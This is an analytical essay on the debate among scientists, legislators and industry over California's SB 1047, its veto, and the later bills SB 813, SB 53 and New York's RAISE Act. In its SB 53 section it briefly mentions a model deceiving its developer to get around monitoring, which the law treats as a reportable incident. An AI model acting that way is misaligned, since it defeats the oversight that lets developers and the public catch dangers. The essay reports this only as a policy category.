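Some investors had dismissed the feared disasters as "science fiction". The professors replied that, if so, companies shouldn't object to being held accountable for preventing them. This argument isn't decisive, because a company in no real danger of causing a catastrophe would still have to write the protocol, pay the auditor and risk a lawsuit over a mistake. Under the July text, it could also have been fined for a breach that harmed nobody. The argument is stronger for the final text, under which developers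 would risk a fine only after actual harm or an imminent threat, but it still doesn't address the cost of compliance.

In their one dated forecast, the professors wrote that removing the bill's basic measures would be a historic mistake, and that this would become more evident "within a year", when more capable models appeared. The 2023 extinction statement made no dated forecast that could be proved wrong.

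#### The economic claims

The professors called it "false" that the bill would hamper innovation and drive startups away. Their argument that startups would not leave is fairly good. It rests on the legal premise that the bill would cover any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. The bill's definition of a developer does not mention location, so this premise is an inference about how far state law extends. If it is right, a company that moved its offices to Texas would still be covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Lessig's legal expertise therefore supports the argument, even though it looks purely economic.

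The law firm Morgan Lewis agreed that startups were less likely to be affected, "at least in the near term", according to ASIS's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The qualification is reasonable because a successful startup may want to train a $100 million model in a few years.

But a law can hamper innovation without driving anyone out. A developer might delay a model, or decide not to publish its *weights*, the numbers that let other people run and modify it. The professors did not discuss this possibility. They also noted that large companies had already volunteered for many of the safety measures, and Fortune confirms that Google, Meta and OpenAI had made such commitments to the Biden administration. That suggests compliance would be inexpensive, but breaking this law could have cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars,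 whereas breaking a voluntary promise brings some bad publicity.

#### "The bare minimum"

Computer science cannot determine the minimum regulation a state should accept. The phrase "bare minimum" had already appeared in June, when staff wrote in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that basic risk assessments were "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" of the industry.

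On 15 August, amendments removed the new regulator and most of the fines from the bill. If the July text was literally the minimum, as the professors had claimed, the final text fell below it, yet all four went on supporting the bill. They could fairly answer that safety tests and liability were the "basic measures" and had survived, but they had not said in advance which measures they would give up.

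### What the other supporters added

On the day of the amendments, Bengio published *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024). In it, he answered Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had argued that the bill would harm American AI. Much of the article repeats the joint letter. Its main addition concerns open models, whose weights anyone can download. Bengio described an open model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse images on a massive scale. The developer forbade this in its terms but could not recall the model. Bengio concluded that society should decide about much more capable models before their release, through "a democratic process" rather than according to the wishes of the most reckless company.

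This argument is stronger than most in the joint letter because it rests on a technical fact that Bengio knows well and critics of the bill can hardly deny. He also conceded that for open models far beyond today's, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise". He noted that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they still controlled, so the developer of an open model could comply without being able to shut down copies on other people's computers. He still hoped for "additional key amendments" to the bill.

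The Office of Senator Scott Wiener published Hinton's statement in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Hinton recalled that forty years earlier nobody, including himself, would have predicted how far AI would progress. He called the bill a "very sensible approach" and wanted "legislation with real teeth". Three weeks earlier he had signed a letter that called the same bill "remarkably light-touch". A law with few duties and large penalties can fit both descriptions, but each suits a different audience. His failure to foresee AI's progress is a better reason to prepare for surprises than to trust any particular forecast, including his own.

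In his own article for The Nation, *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) accused technology companies of claiming to support AI safety while trying to kill the bill. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he compared one criticism to rejecting a bill on wildfires because it does nothing about floods. That is a good reply to critics who wanted a law about other harms, but not to those who doubt that the dangers the bill addresses are real.

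#### Academics who disagreed with one another

In early September the four professors also signed a broader letter, the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, by Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024). Nearly half of its roughly 80 signers were doctoral students. The signers acknowledged "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address", and agreed only that Newsom should sign it. They included Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about current AI, and at least five law professors.

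This admission makes the letter more persuasive, because a legislator who doubts Hinton's fears can see that people with different fears reached the same conclusion. Russell and colleagues were also more open about the bill's drawbacks. They accepted that it might make developers think harder before releasing a model's weights, and argued that this "would not be a bad thing" because nobody can take the weights back. They explained liability better too, noting that developers already had a duty of reasonable care under existing law.

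However, their summary of the liability rules understated what developers could be liable for. They said a developer would pay damages only if four conditions were all met: a catastrophe, a covered model, help that the culprit could not have got elsewhere, and a lack of reasonable care. Those conditions fit the example of the attacked power grid, but the attorney general could also seek a fine for a violation that created an imminent threat, or that caused harm far below $500 million.

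#### People who worked at the companies

About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also backed the bill that month, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. People who have built and released these models know better than professors whether such testing is feasible. The supporters included Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, and the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI. But the group was a small, self-selected part of the industry's workforce, and OpenAI opposed the bill.

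Imbue, an AI developer quoted in *Support for SB 1047*, made a similar point. It said it might build covered models in future and was "proof" that developers could be both safe and competitive. It had not yet built such a model, so it could not know what compliance would cost.

Other supporters stressed how little the bill did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, told readers that, apart from some whistleblower rules, the law would not apply to them unless they spent enough to train a covered model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, wrote that it "does remarkably little". Both meant to calm opponents, but their argument also raises the question of how much the bill would have improved safety.

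### Who organised the support?

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, which in California means they promoted the bill from outside the legislature. They were Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice (later called Encode AI) and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is affiliated with the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

The four professors gave their letter exclusively to TIME, which described them as the letter's co-authors. The bill's campaign website hosts the letter, along with the academics' letter, Imbue's statement and Calvin's overview of the amendments. The campaign also issued the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* of the amended text, which explains the legal terms more clearly than any of the letters. Wiener's office helped place Bengio's article, as Fortune disclosed in a note at the end.

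Such coordination is normal in politics and does not make a claim false, but it means four seemingly separate endorsements may come partly from the same people. Hinton signed the professors' letter, the academics' letter and the employees' statement, and also gave Wiener a quotation. Bengio, Lessig and Russell each signed two of the letters.

Wiener's press release on the Assembly vote of 28 August reuses earlier campaign material. It describes Bengio's article as published "today", though Fortune dates the article 15 August. Wiener's office probably wrote that part for the earlier committee vote, so Hinton's quotation may also predate the bill's final text.

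## Why did other scientists oppose SB 1047, and why was it vetoed?

Some opponents of SB 1047 were as eminent as the four professors who supported it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, often called the "godmother of AI", criticized the bill in Fortune on 6 August 2024, the day before the professors' letter. Andrew Ng, who founded the research team Google Brain and teaches at Stanford, wrote against it more than once. LeCun, another Turing Award winner, signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto, as did professors at Berkeley and Stanford. Li and Ng both said they wanted some regulation of AI but opposed this bill.

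### Would the bill have harmed open models?

Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, argued that the bill would "shackle" open-source development. She wrote that every model above the threshold would need a "kill switch" that let the developer shut it down at any time, and that programmers would therefore hesitate to build on it.

Fei-Fei Li was wrong about the bill's text, which exempted copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown requirement. Gary Marcus pointed this out in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, and Bengio did the same in his own reply.

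Liability was a better reason to worry about open models. Ng noted in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that nobody knew how to stop people who had a model's weights from removing its safety training through further training. A developer who published a covered model couldn't count on its safeguards surviving. If the law also required reasonable care, a cautious company lawyer might advise against publishing. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, thought that compliance would remain "a significant burden" for open-source developers even after the amendments.

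Supporters largely accepted that the bill would discourage some releases. In the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, Russell and his co-signers welcomed this where the risks were "real and unreasonable". Wiener instead stressed the bill's limits and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), answered the open-source community's concerns by pointing to the $10 million threshold for further training. So the two sides mostly disagreed about whether fewer open releases would be a loss.

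Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, thought it would be. In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she cited a July 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. The report was good evidence about the models of 2024, but SB 1047 would not have covered any of them.

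The University of California researchers doubted that open models would stay exempt for long. According to CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill, they complained of "the insufficiency of near-term carve outs for open-weight models". They were probably right about the best open models. The most capable models kept getting more expensive to train, and the best open ones would probably have crossed the bill's $100 million threshold within a few years. But the threshold would rise only with inflation while computing got cheaper, so a model that cost $120 million to train would no longer be covered once computing prices had halved.

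Policy groups that opposed the bill disliked this feature for the opposite reason. In a joint letter on the website of the International Center for Law & Economics, they called it "nonsensical" that one company would be regulated permanently while a rival could train an equivalent model more cheaply six months later and avoid regulation.

### Would university research have suffered?

Li predicted that SB 1047 would be a "death knell" for academic AI. Students learn by studying open models, she wrote, and universities already have far less data and computing power than large companies. She conceded that academic models were below the bill's threshold, but said the bill would cover them if public investment in university AI rose enough.

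Marcus replied that an organisation able to spend $100 million on training is hardly "little tech". The same is true of a university, and if one ever did train such a model, it is unclear why the public should want it tested less carefully than Google's. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, made a more careful version of Li's point in Goldman (2024), *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. He said that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers may also train large models, and that these help outsiders to understand the technology. But he also said that the bill's aim of making developers more accountable matched positions Hugging Face had taken before.

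The bill would have had little direct effect on universities, but the indirect effect could have been large. Academics study models that companies give away, and if Meta stopped doing so, a Berkeley laboratory would have less to study. Safety researchers would too. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, rightly argued that outsiders can more easily test a model they can download. The four professors left this drawback of the bill out of their letter.

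The bill also included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would serve universities. Mozilla and Lofgren praised the plan. After the August amendments, opponents led by groups such as the technology trade association NetChoice (2024) complained that it had been reduced to a feasibility study.

### Should the law regulate the model or its use?

Ng's main objection was that legislators should regulate the applications of AI and leave the technology alone. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers had to pay for the damage done by bombs, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. Ng thought nobody could judge an AI product's safety by examining its model, just as nobody can judge a blender's safety by examining its motor.

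Regulating applications rather than models works well for most harms. If a bank uses a model to reject loan applicants unfairly, the state can regulate the bank, and the model's developer may not even know what happened. But this approach works badly for the harms in SB 1047. Russell and his co-signers asked what the "application" would be when a criminal used a model to inflict massive damage. The attack is already illegal, and a rule about applications won't deter someone prepared to commit mass murder. The developer may be the only law-abiding party able to prevent it. The bill also made an exception for help available elsewhere, so it would not have covered anything as easy to buy as a motor.

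Ng wrote in Time, after the Assembly had passed the final text, that no provider can "guarantee" that nobody will misuse its technology. Li had written that no developer can predict every use. Both were right, but the bill required neither a guarantee nor a complete prediction. Ng acknowledged that amendments had made the bill "less bad", and mentioned the end of the perjury penalty and the new cost thresholds. He didn't mention the amendment that most weakened his argument, which changed the standard to reasonable care.

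Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued in a comment attached to the *Open Letter* that companies would avoid liability by doing exactly what everyone else did, which would make new approaches to safety legally risky. Russell and his co-signers expected the opposite because they thought the standard of care would rise as methods improved. Both predictions are plausible, since a court would have weighed both competitors' protocols and the developer's own investigation of the risk.

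Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), members of Congress from California, proposed controlling the physical tools needed to make weapons. This is promising for biological and chemical weapons, because instructions are of little use without materials and equipment, but it would not help prevent a cyberattack on a power grid.

### How weak was the evidence for the risks?

The University of California researchers called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". They also objected to the "unscientific nature" of risk forecasts and of tests of what models can do.

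Lofgren gave the fullest version of this objection. The bill referred developers to National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidance that didn't yet exist. Without standard tests, she wrote, a developer could not confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. The trade association SIIA (2024) had already asked legislators to let NIST finish its work first.

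The bill was about models more powerful than any that existed, so the lack of past disasters proves little, and supporters had no disasters to cite either. Lofgren's complaint about testing is harder to answer. If nobody knows which tests reveal a dangerous ability, neither a company nor a court can say what counts as careful testing. Russell and his co-signers replied that leading developers had promised at a summit in Seoul to assess severe risks and not to release a model whose risks they couldn't contain. The state can require what companies have already promised to do. That is a good answer to the companies, but not to a professor who never believed the tests meant much.

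NetChoice and seven allied groups called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research that they said showed language models cannot learn independently and so pose no existential threat to humanity. But a model doesn't have to learn independently to help a criminal with a weapon, and the bill covered disasters far smaller than extinction.

Li and Lofgren also complained that the bill did not address present harms such as deepfakes and bias. Wiener told Goldman that other California bills dealt with those, and that "You can't do everything in one bill". This answers the complaint, since the legislature was considering dozens of those other bills.

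LeCun disagreed about the technology itself. In September, responding to Hinton's endorsement of a letter from AI companies' employees, he wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. According to VentureBeat, he blamed their inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". Such failings could explain why a young engineer was mistaken, but they don't show that she was, and Hinton was not inexperienced and no longer worked for an AI company. LeCun's forecast deserves as much attention as Hinton's, but both are only informed guesses, despite the prizes the two men have won.

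### Opposition from Congress and industry

Lofgren's letter to Wiener is dated 7 August, the same day as the professors' letter. She wrote that she rarely gave the state legislature her views. She supported the whistleblower rules, but repeated Li's mistake about the kill switch. She also warned that companies might leave California or withhold models there, citing Meta's decision not to release an advanced model in Europe. That decision shows that rules can lead a company to withhold a product, though the law and the kind of rule were different.

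On 15 August, eight Californian Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill, which the legislature had not yet passed. They said it created "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit", GovTech reported. The committee amended the bill the same day. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo told the Assembly's speaker that the bill's author had made "great improvements", but they still opposed it. They argued that regulating frontier AI was a federal responsibility, and that developers in other states could publish models that Californians would then download. In making the second argument, they overlooked that the bill appeared to apply to developers outside California, though the state could hardly have enforced it against a foreign developer with no business there.

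Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and sided with Li, according to Fortune. So Li's reputation may have helped an error in her article spread among Democrats.

Investors and trade groups wrote their own letters. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) predicted "severe unintended consequences that could stifle innovation, harm California's economy" and undermine American leadership. The policy groups' joint letter contains the same sentence, word for word. The main claim of the *Open Letter* also nearly repeats a sentence from a letter Andreessen Horowitz published in June. Like the supporters, the opponents had people who drafted text for others to sign.

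### Who stood to gain?

Each side accused the other of acting for money. Some of the facts are easy to establish.

| Person or group | Position | Tie | How public was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Against | Co-founded World Labs, which raised $230 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz | Fortune's note on the author left it out |
| Ng | Against | Runs an AI investment fund and several companies; sits on Amazon's board | Time listed the fund and companies but not Amazon |
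| LeCun | Against | Chief AI scientist at Meta, which publishes open models | He signed as a New York University professor |
| Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia | Against | Co-founded Databricks, which publishes open models | They signed as Berkeley professors |
| Dan Hendrycks | For | Advised xAI; co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI models for weaknesses | Goldman reported the xAI post in July |
| Center for AI Safety | For | Funded by Open Philanthropy, a large donor to work on extinction risk | Goldman reported it in July |

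The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, complained that neither Fortune nor the politicians who relied on Li had mentioned her company, World Labs. He was right about the article, though Fortune (2024) did report the company and its $230 million in funding seven weeks later, in its story on the veto. The omission is less serious than it sounds, because the bill would have covered World Labs only if it had spent nearly half of that money training one model. Her investor, which funds many companies and had campaigned against the bill, had a bigger stake. This doesn't show that the investor influenced what she wrote, but readers should have been told about the connection.

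LeCun's interest was more direct, because Meta was likely to train covered models and wanted to give them away. But he had long been sceptical about AI catastrophe, and his comments on SB 1047 were predictable from his earlier statements.

One signer of the *Open Letter* alleged that supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill. The allegation best fits Gray Swan, because mandatory tests and audits would create customers for a testing company. Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan in July 2024, before the final votes. His post at xAI counts against the allegation, because the bill would probably have covered xAI, which gave the company a commercial reason to oppose it. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill anyway.

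Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, mocked the number of groups supporting the bill that had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes extinction risk seriously. A charity like Open Philanthropy doesn't profit from a safety law, but Tan had a fair point, since groups with the same funder are not independent of each other.

Politicians had interests too. Fortune noted that Wiener was eyeing Pelosi's seat in Congress, where he might face her daughter.

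A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim, and most of these claims can be checked. Li's account of the kill switch would be wrong even if she had no company, and Ng's point about stripping safety training is right even though he runs an AI fund.

### What can a lawmaker learn from the signatures?

In August 2024, Turing Award winners were on both sides of the debate over SB 1047. At Berkeley, Russell and the statistician Bin Yu supported the bill, while Stoica, Zaharia and Joseph Gonzalez opposed it. Berkeley also belonged to the AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta that published *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*.

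The *Open Letter* had 228 signatories and the academics' letter about 80, but these numbers don't show which view was more common among experts. Most signatories of the *Open Letter* are company founders, investors and engineers, and at least four people appear on it twice, three of them from one company, Kindo. Nearly half the signatories of the academics' letter are doctoral students. Even if every signatory were an expert and counted once, a long list could represent a small minority. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20,000 people do research on AI and only 2 per cent of them oppose a bill. That is 400 people, more than signed either letter. Only a survey of a representative sample could show how opinion was divided.

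The lists of signatories show that informed people disagreed, so neither side could truthfully claim that the science was settled. They also show that some AI company employees signed in support of the bill although their employers opposed it. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, concluded after the amendments that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". In June its chief executive had said that such regulation was premature. A regulated company's support is more persuasive than a rival's or a campaigner's, although a large developer may also welcome rules that smaller competitors would find harder to meet.

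A busy legislator could also have her staff sort the claims. They could check whether the bill demanded a kill switch for downloaded models by reading it. The two camps already agreed on the technical question of whether further training can remove safeguards. That leaves two questions. One is how dangerous the next models will be, and the experts were guessing about that. The other is how much innovation is worth giving up for a small reduction in risk, and a professor's opinion on that should count the same as anyone else's.

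### The polls

The bill's sponsors claimed the support of 77 per cent of California voters. That figure came from a Center for AI Safety poll about a proposal to require companies to test AI models for safety risks. In a poll commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce, 28 per cent supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it. The Chamber's question included statements that the law would create a new state agency, could expose small startups to fines of tens of millions of dollars, and might drive companies and jobs out of California. It left out the disasters that the bill was meant to prevent.

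The chamber's wording was much more slanted, because the bill's threshold exempted almost all small startups. But the sponsors' question was slanted too, because it didn't mention the cost of safety testing. The polls suggest that most Californians liked the idea of testing and that few had a settled opinion on SB 1047, so Newsom had little reason to fear the voters whichever way he decided.

### Newsom's reasons

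Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Overriding a veto requires two thirds of each house, and the Assembly had passed the final text with 48 votes, six short of that.

In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom criticised the bill for regulating models according to their cost and size rather than the danger they posed. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical evidence.

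But Newsom rejected some of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He did not cite open models, the centre of Li's case, among his reasons for the veto.

Newsom's first two complaints call for opposite changes to the bill. If small models are dangerous, it should have covered more models, which would have burdened the startups and academics whom opponents wanted to protect, but if it was too strict about harmless uses, it should have covered fewer. Regulating AI systems according to how people use them could meet both complaints. That is close to Ng's proposal and has the same weakness, because terrorists would not register their uses as high-risk. The complaint about basic functions also misdescribes the bill, which required developers to assess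 models for catastrophic harms and set no standards for ordinary tasks such as drafting emails.

### Did the professors' letter answer him?

Bengio and colleagues had anticipated only some of the objections to the bill. They argued that startups wouldn't leave California and that Congress couldn't be relied on to act, and Newsom came close to agreeing with them on the second point.

The letter's signers praised the $100 million threshold because it spared small companies. Newsom treated the threshold as the bill's main flaw, and their letter doesn't explain why a model's size is a reasonable guide to its danger. The three computer scientists among them could have explained with authority that more computing power generally produces a more capable model, and that the largest models tend to gain new abilities first. They could then have conceded that a small model trained for biology might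 also be dangerous, and argued that a law can start with the most likely source of danger.

They also did not answer the demand for evidence. In September, Russell and his co-signers gave a better answer on regulating use, with the example of a criminal who has no "application" to regulate.

Better answers might not have changed Newsom's decision. He was also hearing from Pelosi, other members of Congress and several of California's richest companies, and his published reasons may not have been his only ones. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren welcomed the veto, saying that risk rules should rest on "empirical data", which was close to Newsom's own reasoning.

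### The expert group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would help the state develop guardrails for AI. Li would lead the work with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court who heads the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. None of the four professors who had written in support of the bill was among the leaders. Supporters could reasonably complain that the governor had put a prominent opponent in charge of designing the alternative.

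The group issued a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, that June. The report neither endorsed nor opposed any bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety and security practices and their tests before release. It also favoured assessments by outside experts, legal protection for good-faith assessors and for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Like Newsom, it advised against basing thresholds on computing power alone.

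These recommendations cover much of what was in SB 1047. The main omissions are the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down and the special penalties for developers whose carelessness leads to catastrophe. The group's view of evidence was also closer to the professors' than to Lofgren's. It held that policy need not wait for observed harm and can draw on modelling, expert judgement and the history of other industries such as tobacco. It also reported that evidence that AI could contribute to biological and other weapons had grown since the veto.

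The four professors were partly vindicated when a group co-led by Li, their best-known critic, accepted that frontier models carry serious risks and that voluntary secrecy is not good enough. Li was partly vindicated too, because she had offered in her article to work with Wiener on a better law, and he drew on the group's recommendations for his next bill, SB 53.

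## Which AI bills did the same scientists support after the veto?

Less than seven months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the four professors who had supported it in writing endorsed another California bill, SB 813. SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions, while SB 813 offered legal protection to developers who volunteered for inspection. During 2025 Hinton and Bengio also supported two laws with mandatory rules, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

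### The case for SB 813

Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the bill and published the letter of 17 April 2025. The 21 signers called the bill the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". They reasoned that a government agency will struggle to write rules that stay relevant, because nobody can forecast what AI will be able to do, or when. Independent experts, they argued, could set safety standards and revise them as the technology changed.

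Computer scientists can vouch for the first half of this argument, but the second half is about institutions. A private body might revise its standards quickly and still set them too low. Some of the other 17 signers work on policy, such as Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Others had closer ties to the scientists' earlier causes, such as Mark Nitzberg, who works at Russell's centre in Berkeley, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

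Parts of the letter did not match the bill well. The signers wrote that "industry leaders" would help run the new private bodies, but under the bill the attorney general would weigh each body's independence from the AI industry, and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that industry had been shut out. The signers also called the scheme "first-of-its-kind" but wrote in the next paragraph that the model "has been used before". Perhaps they meant that other industries had used it, but they named none.

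### How would certification have worked?

The letter's signers were supporting the text of 26 March 2025, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee set out in its analysis. It would have worked like this:

1. A private organisation applies to the attorney general to become a "multistakeholder regulatory organization", or MRO. It submits a plan for auditing AI developers, which must deal with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and models that act on their own or escape.
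2. The attorney general judges the applicant's staff, methods and independence, and approves it for three years. She or he must approve at least one applicant and cannot rewrite anyone's plan.
3. A developer that wants a certificate lets an MRO audit it. The MRO checks that the developer takes "heightened care" and follows best practice, and can later withdraw the certificate.
4. Someone whom the AI system has injured, or whose property it has damaged, goes to court. If the system had a certificate at the time, the defendant has an *affirmative defence*, which defeats the claim even if the defendant was careless. The only exception is intentional misconduct.
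5. The attorney general can revoke an MRO's approval if, for example, its plan was misleading or a system it certified causes significant harm.

The protection in step 4, called the safe harbour, was the reason for companies to volunteer for certification. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies that certification could become "a strategic asset that delivers legal protection and reputational advantage". A private auditor has no power to demand a company's internal test results, but the company might hand them over in return for protection from lawsuits.

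### Was the protection worth its price?

The Senate committee's staff liked the idea of outside experts checking developers but objected to adding immunity. They thought the customer trust gained from certification might be enough of a reward.

They gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. A car kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer, because neither had meant to kill anyone. The bill would also have rewarded companies for not investigating, since a company that never looked for a danger would be hard to accuse of causing harm on purpose.

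The staff doubted that the MROs would make up for this. The MROs would compete for customers, and a lenient auditor attracts more of them. Each MRO would also audit its own independence. The attorney general would have to supervise the MROs with no clear way to monitor them between their annual reports.

Fathom had told the staff that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified to become MROs, and that it was one of them. It was therefore sponsoring a bill that could have given it a regulatory role. According to its announcement of the letter, Fathom does not take donations from corporations, so AI companies were not funding a potential regulator. But the signers did not mention Fathom's possible role, which readers of the letter would have wanted to know about.

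Hardly anyone besides the signers supported the bill at that stage. Consumer lawyers and children's advocates opposed the immunity. The Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to the vague standards and the lack of industry involvement. TechNet wanted California to rely on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

A defender of the safe harbour could reply that few developers will volunteer for audits without a reward. Suppose, with invented figures, that fear of lawsuits prevents 30 of every 100 accidents and a good audit would prevent 40. If half of all developers are audited in exchange for immunity, 35 per 100 are prevented on average. Auditing developers who could still be sued would prevent 58 if the two effects were independent. But if only a tenth of developers volunteered on those terms, the average would be about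 33, slightly worse than with immunity. If audits prevented only 25, however, exchanging immunity for audits at half of developers would lower the average to 27.5, below the 30 prevented with no law.

So the case for SB 813 depended on how good the audits would be and how much developers already feared lawsuits. The signers gave no evidence on either. The staff gave good reasons to expect lenient audits but had no evidence on how much developers feared lawsuits.

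### What became of the safe harbour?

McNerney made concessions in two stages. In April 2025 he agreed to replace the affirmative defence with a *rebuttable presumption* of due care. A court would assume that a certified developer had been careful until the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. The injured person already has to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, so the presumption would have given the developer little extra protection. McNerney also limited the protection to developers, so the company in the self-driving example would have lost it completely.

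McNerney had rewritten SB 813 by the summer of 2026. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version that would set up a seven-member state commission, including representatives of AI businesses, workers and academic safety researchers. The commission would publish a *minimum compliance standard* that auditors would use to check whether an AI system obeys California law, and an *advanced safety standard* for checking whether it goes well beyond the law. Auditors with the expertise to apply the advanced standard could become "independent verification organizations", which would replace the MROs in the earlier version. The scheme would start only if AB 1405, a companion bill on registering AI auditors, also became law.

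The bill no longer included the safe harbour. If someone sued over harm from an audited system, the audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court could see a good audit report and still find the developer careless. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued in 2025 that courts could already treat compliance with good standards this way, so the opponents won the argument over liability.

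The new version drew wider support, including from Oakland Privacy, the Omidyar Network and a state oversight body, the Little Hoover Commission. Encode AI, a sponsor of SB 1047, offered support if the legislature could appoint some of the commissioners, and McNerney agreed. TechNet still opposed the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless McNerney made further changes. The Chamber doubted that seven people could know enough about medicine, banking, transport and every other field that uses AI.

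Newsom signed an amended version of SB 813 in September 2026. The signers of the 2025 letter had praised a safe harbour and a system of MROs, but the legislature later removed both, so the law can't be credited to their letter. The 2026 list of supporters includes "4 Academics" without their names, so it is unclear whether the four professors supported the new version.

### SB 53: a law about disclosure

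Hinton and Bengio endorsed SB 53. Encode AI published their statements in July 2025, while the Assembly was still amending the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

Senator Wiener, who had written SB 1047, followed the advice of Newsom's expert group in the new bill. It required developers of the largest models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, but did not specify how safe the models had to be. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a developer had to describe "whether and how" it handled such risks. A developer could comply by publishing a poor plan, but it could not lie about the risks, and outsiders could compare its plan with its rivals' plans.

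The bill also required developers to report *critical safety incidents* to the state within 15 days. In the July version, these included the theft of a model's weights and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. The state has few other ways to learn of these incidents, since there may be no victim to complain.

SB 53 required much less than Hinton and Bengio had asked for a year earlier. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, whereas the July amendments to SB 53 only required them to disclose whether they could. The amendments would also have made yearly outside audits mandatory from 2030, giving the small auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the bill became law.

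Few opponents of the vetoed bill also opposed SB 53, which the Senate passed 37–0. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it, but most of the technology trade groups asked for changes instead.

Bengio also helped the bill through the International AI Safety Report, which he led. The Assembly staff opened their analysis with the report's warning that acting early on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared". This addressed Newsom's complaint about evidence better than the 2024 letter had, because it conceded that early rules could turn out to be a mistake.

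### The RAISE Act, before and after the governor

Nearly 40 experts, including Bengio and Hinton, signed a letter supporting New York's RAISE Act, the closest successor to SB 1047. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act kept SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), it also covered cheaper models made by *distillation*, which means training a small model on a large one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. This closed a gap for companies that copy a powerful model's abilities for much less money.

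According to Andrews, in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, the New York bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model, review them every year and disclose safety incidents. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Private individuals could not sue under the bill, but it did not affect their other legal rights.

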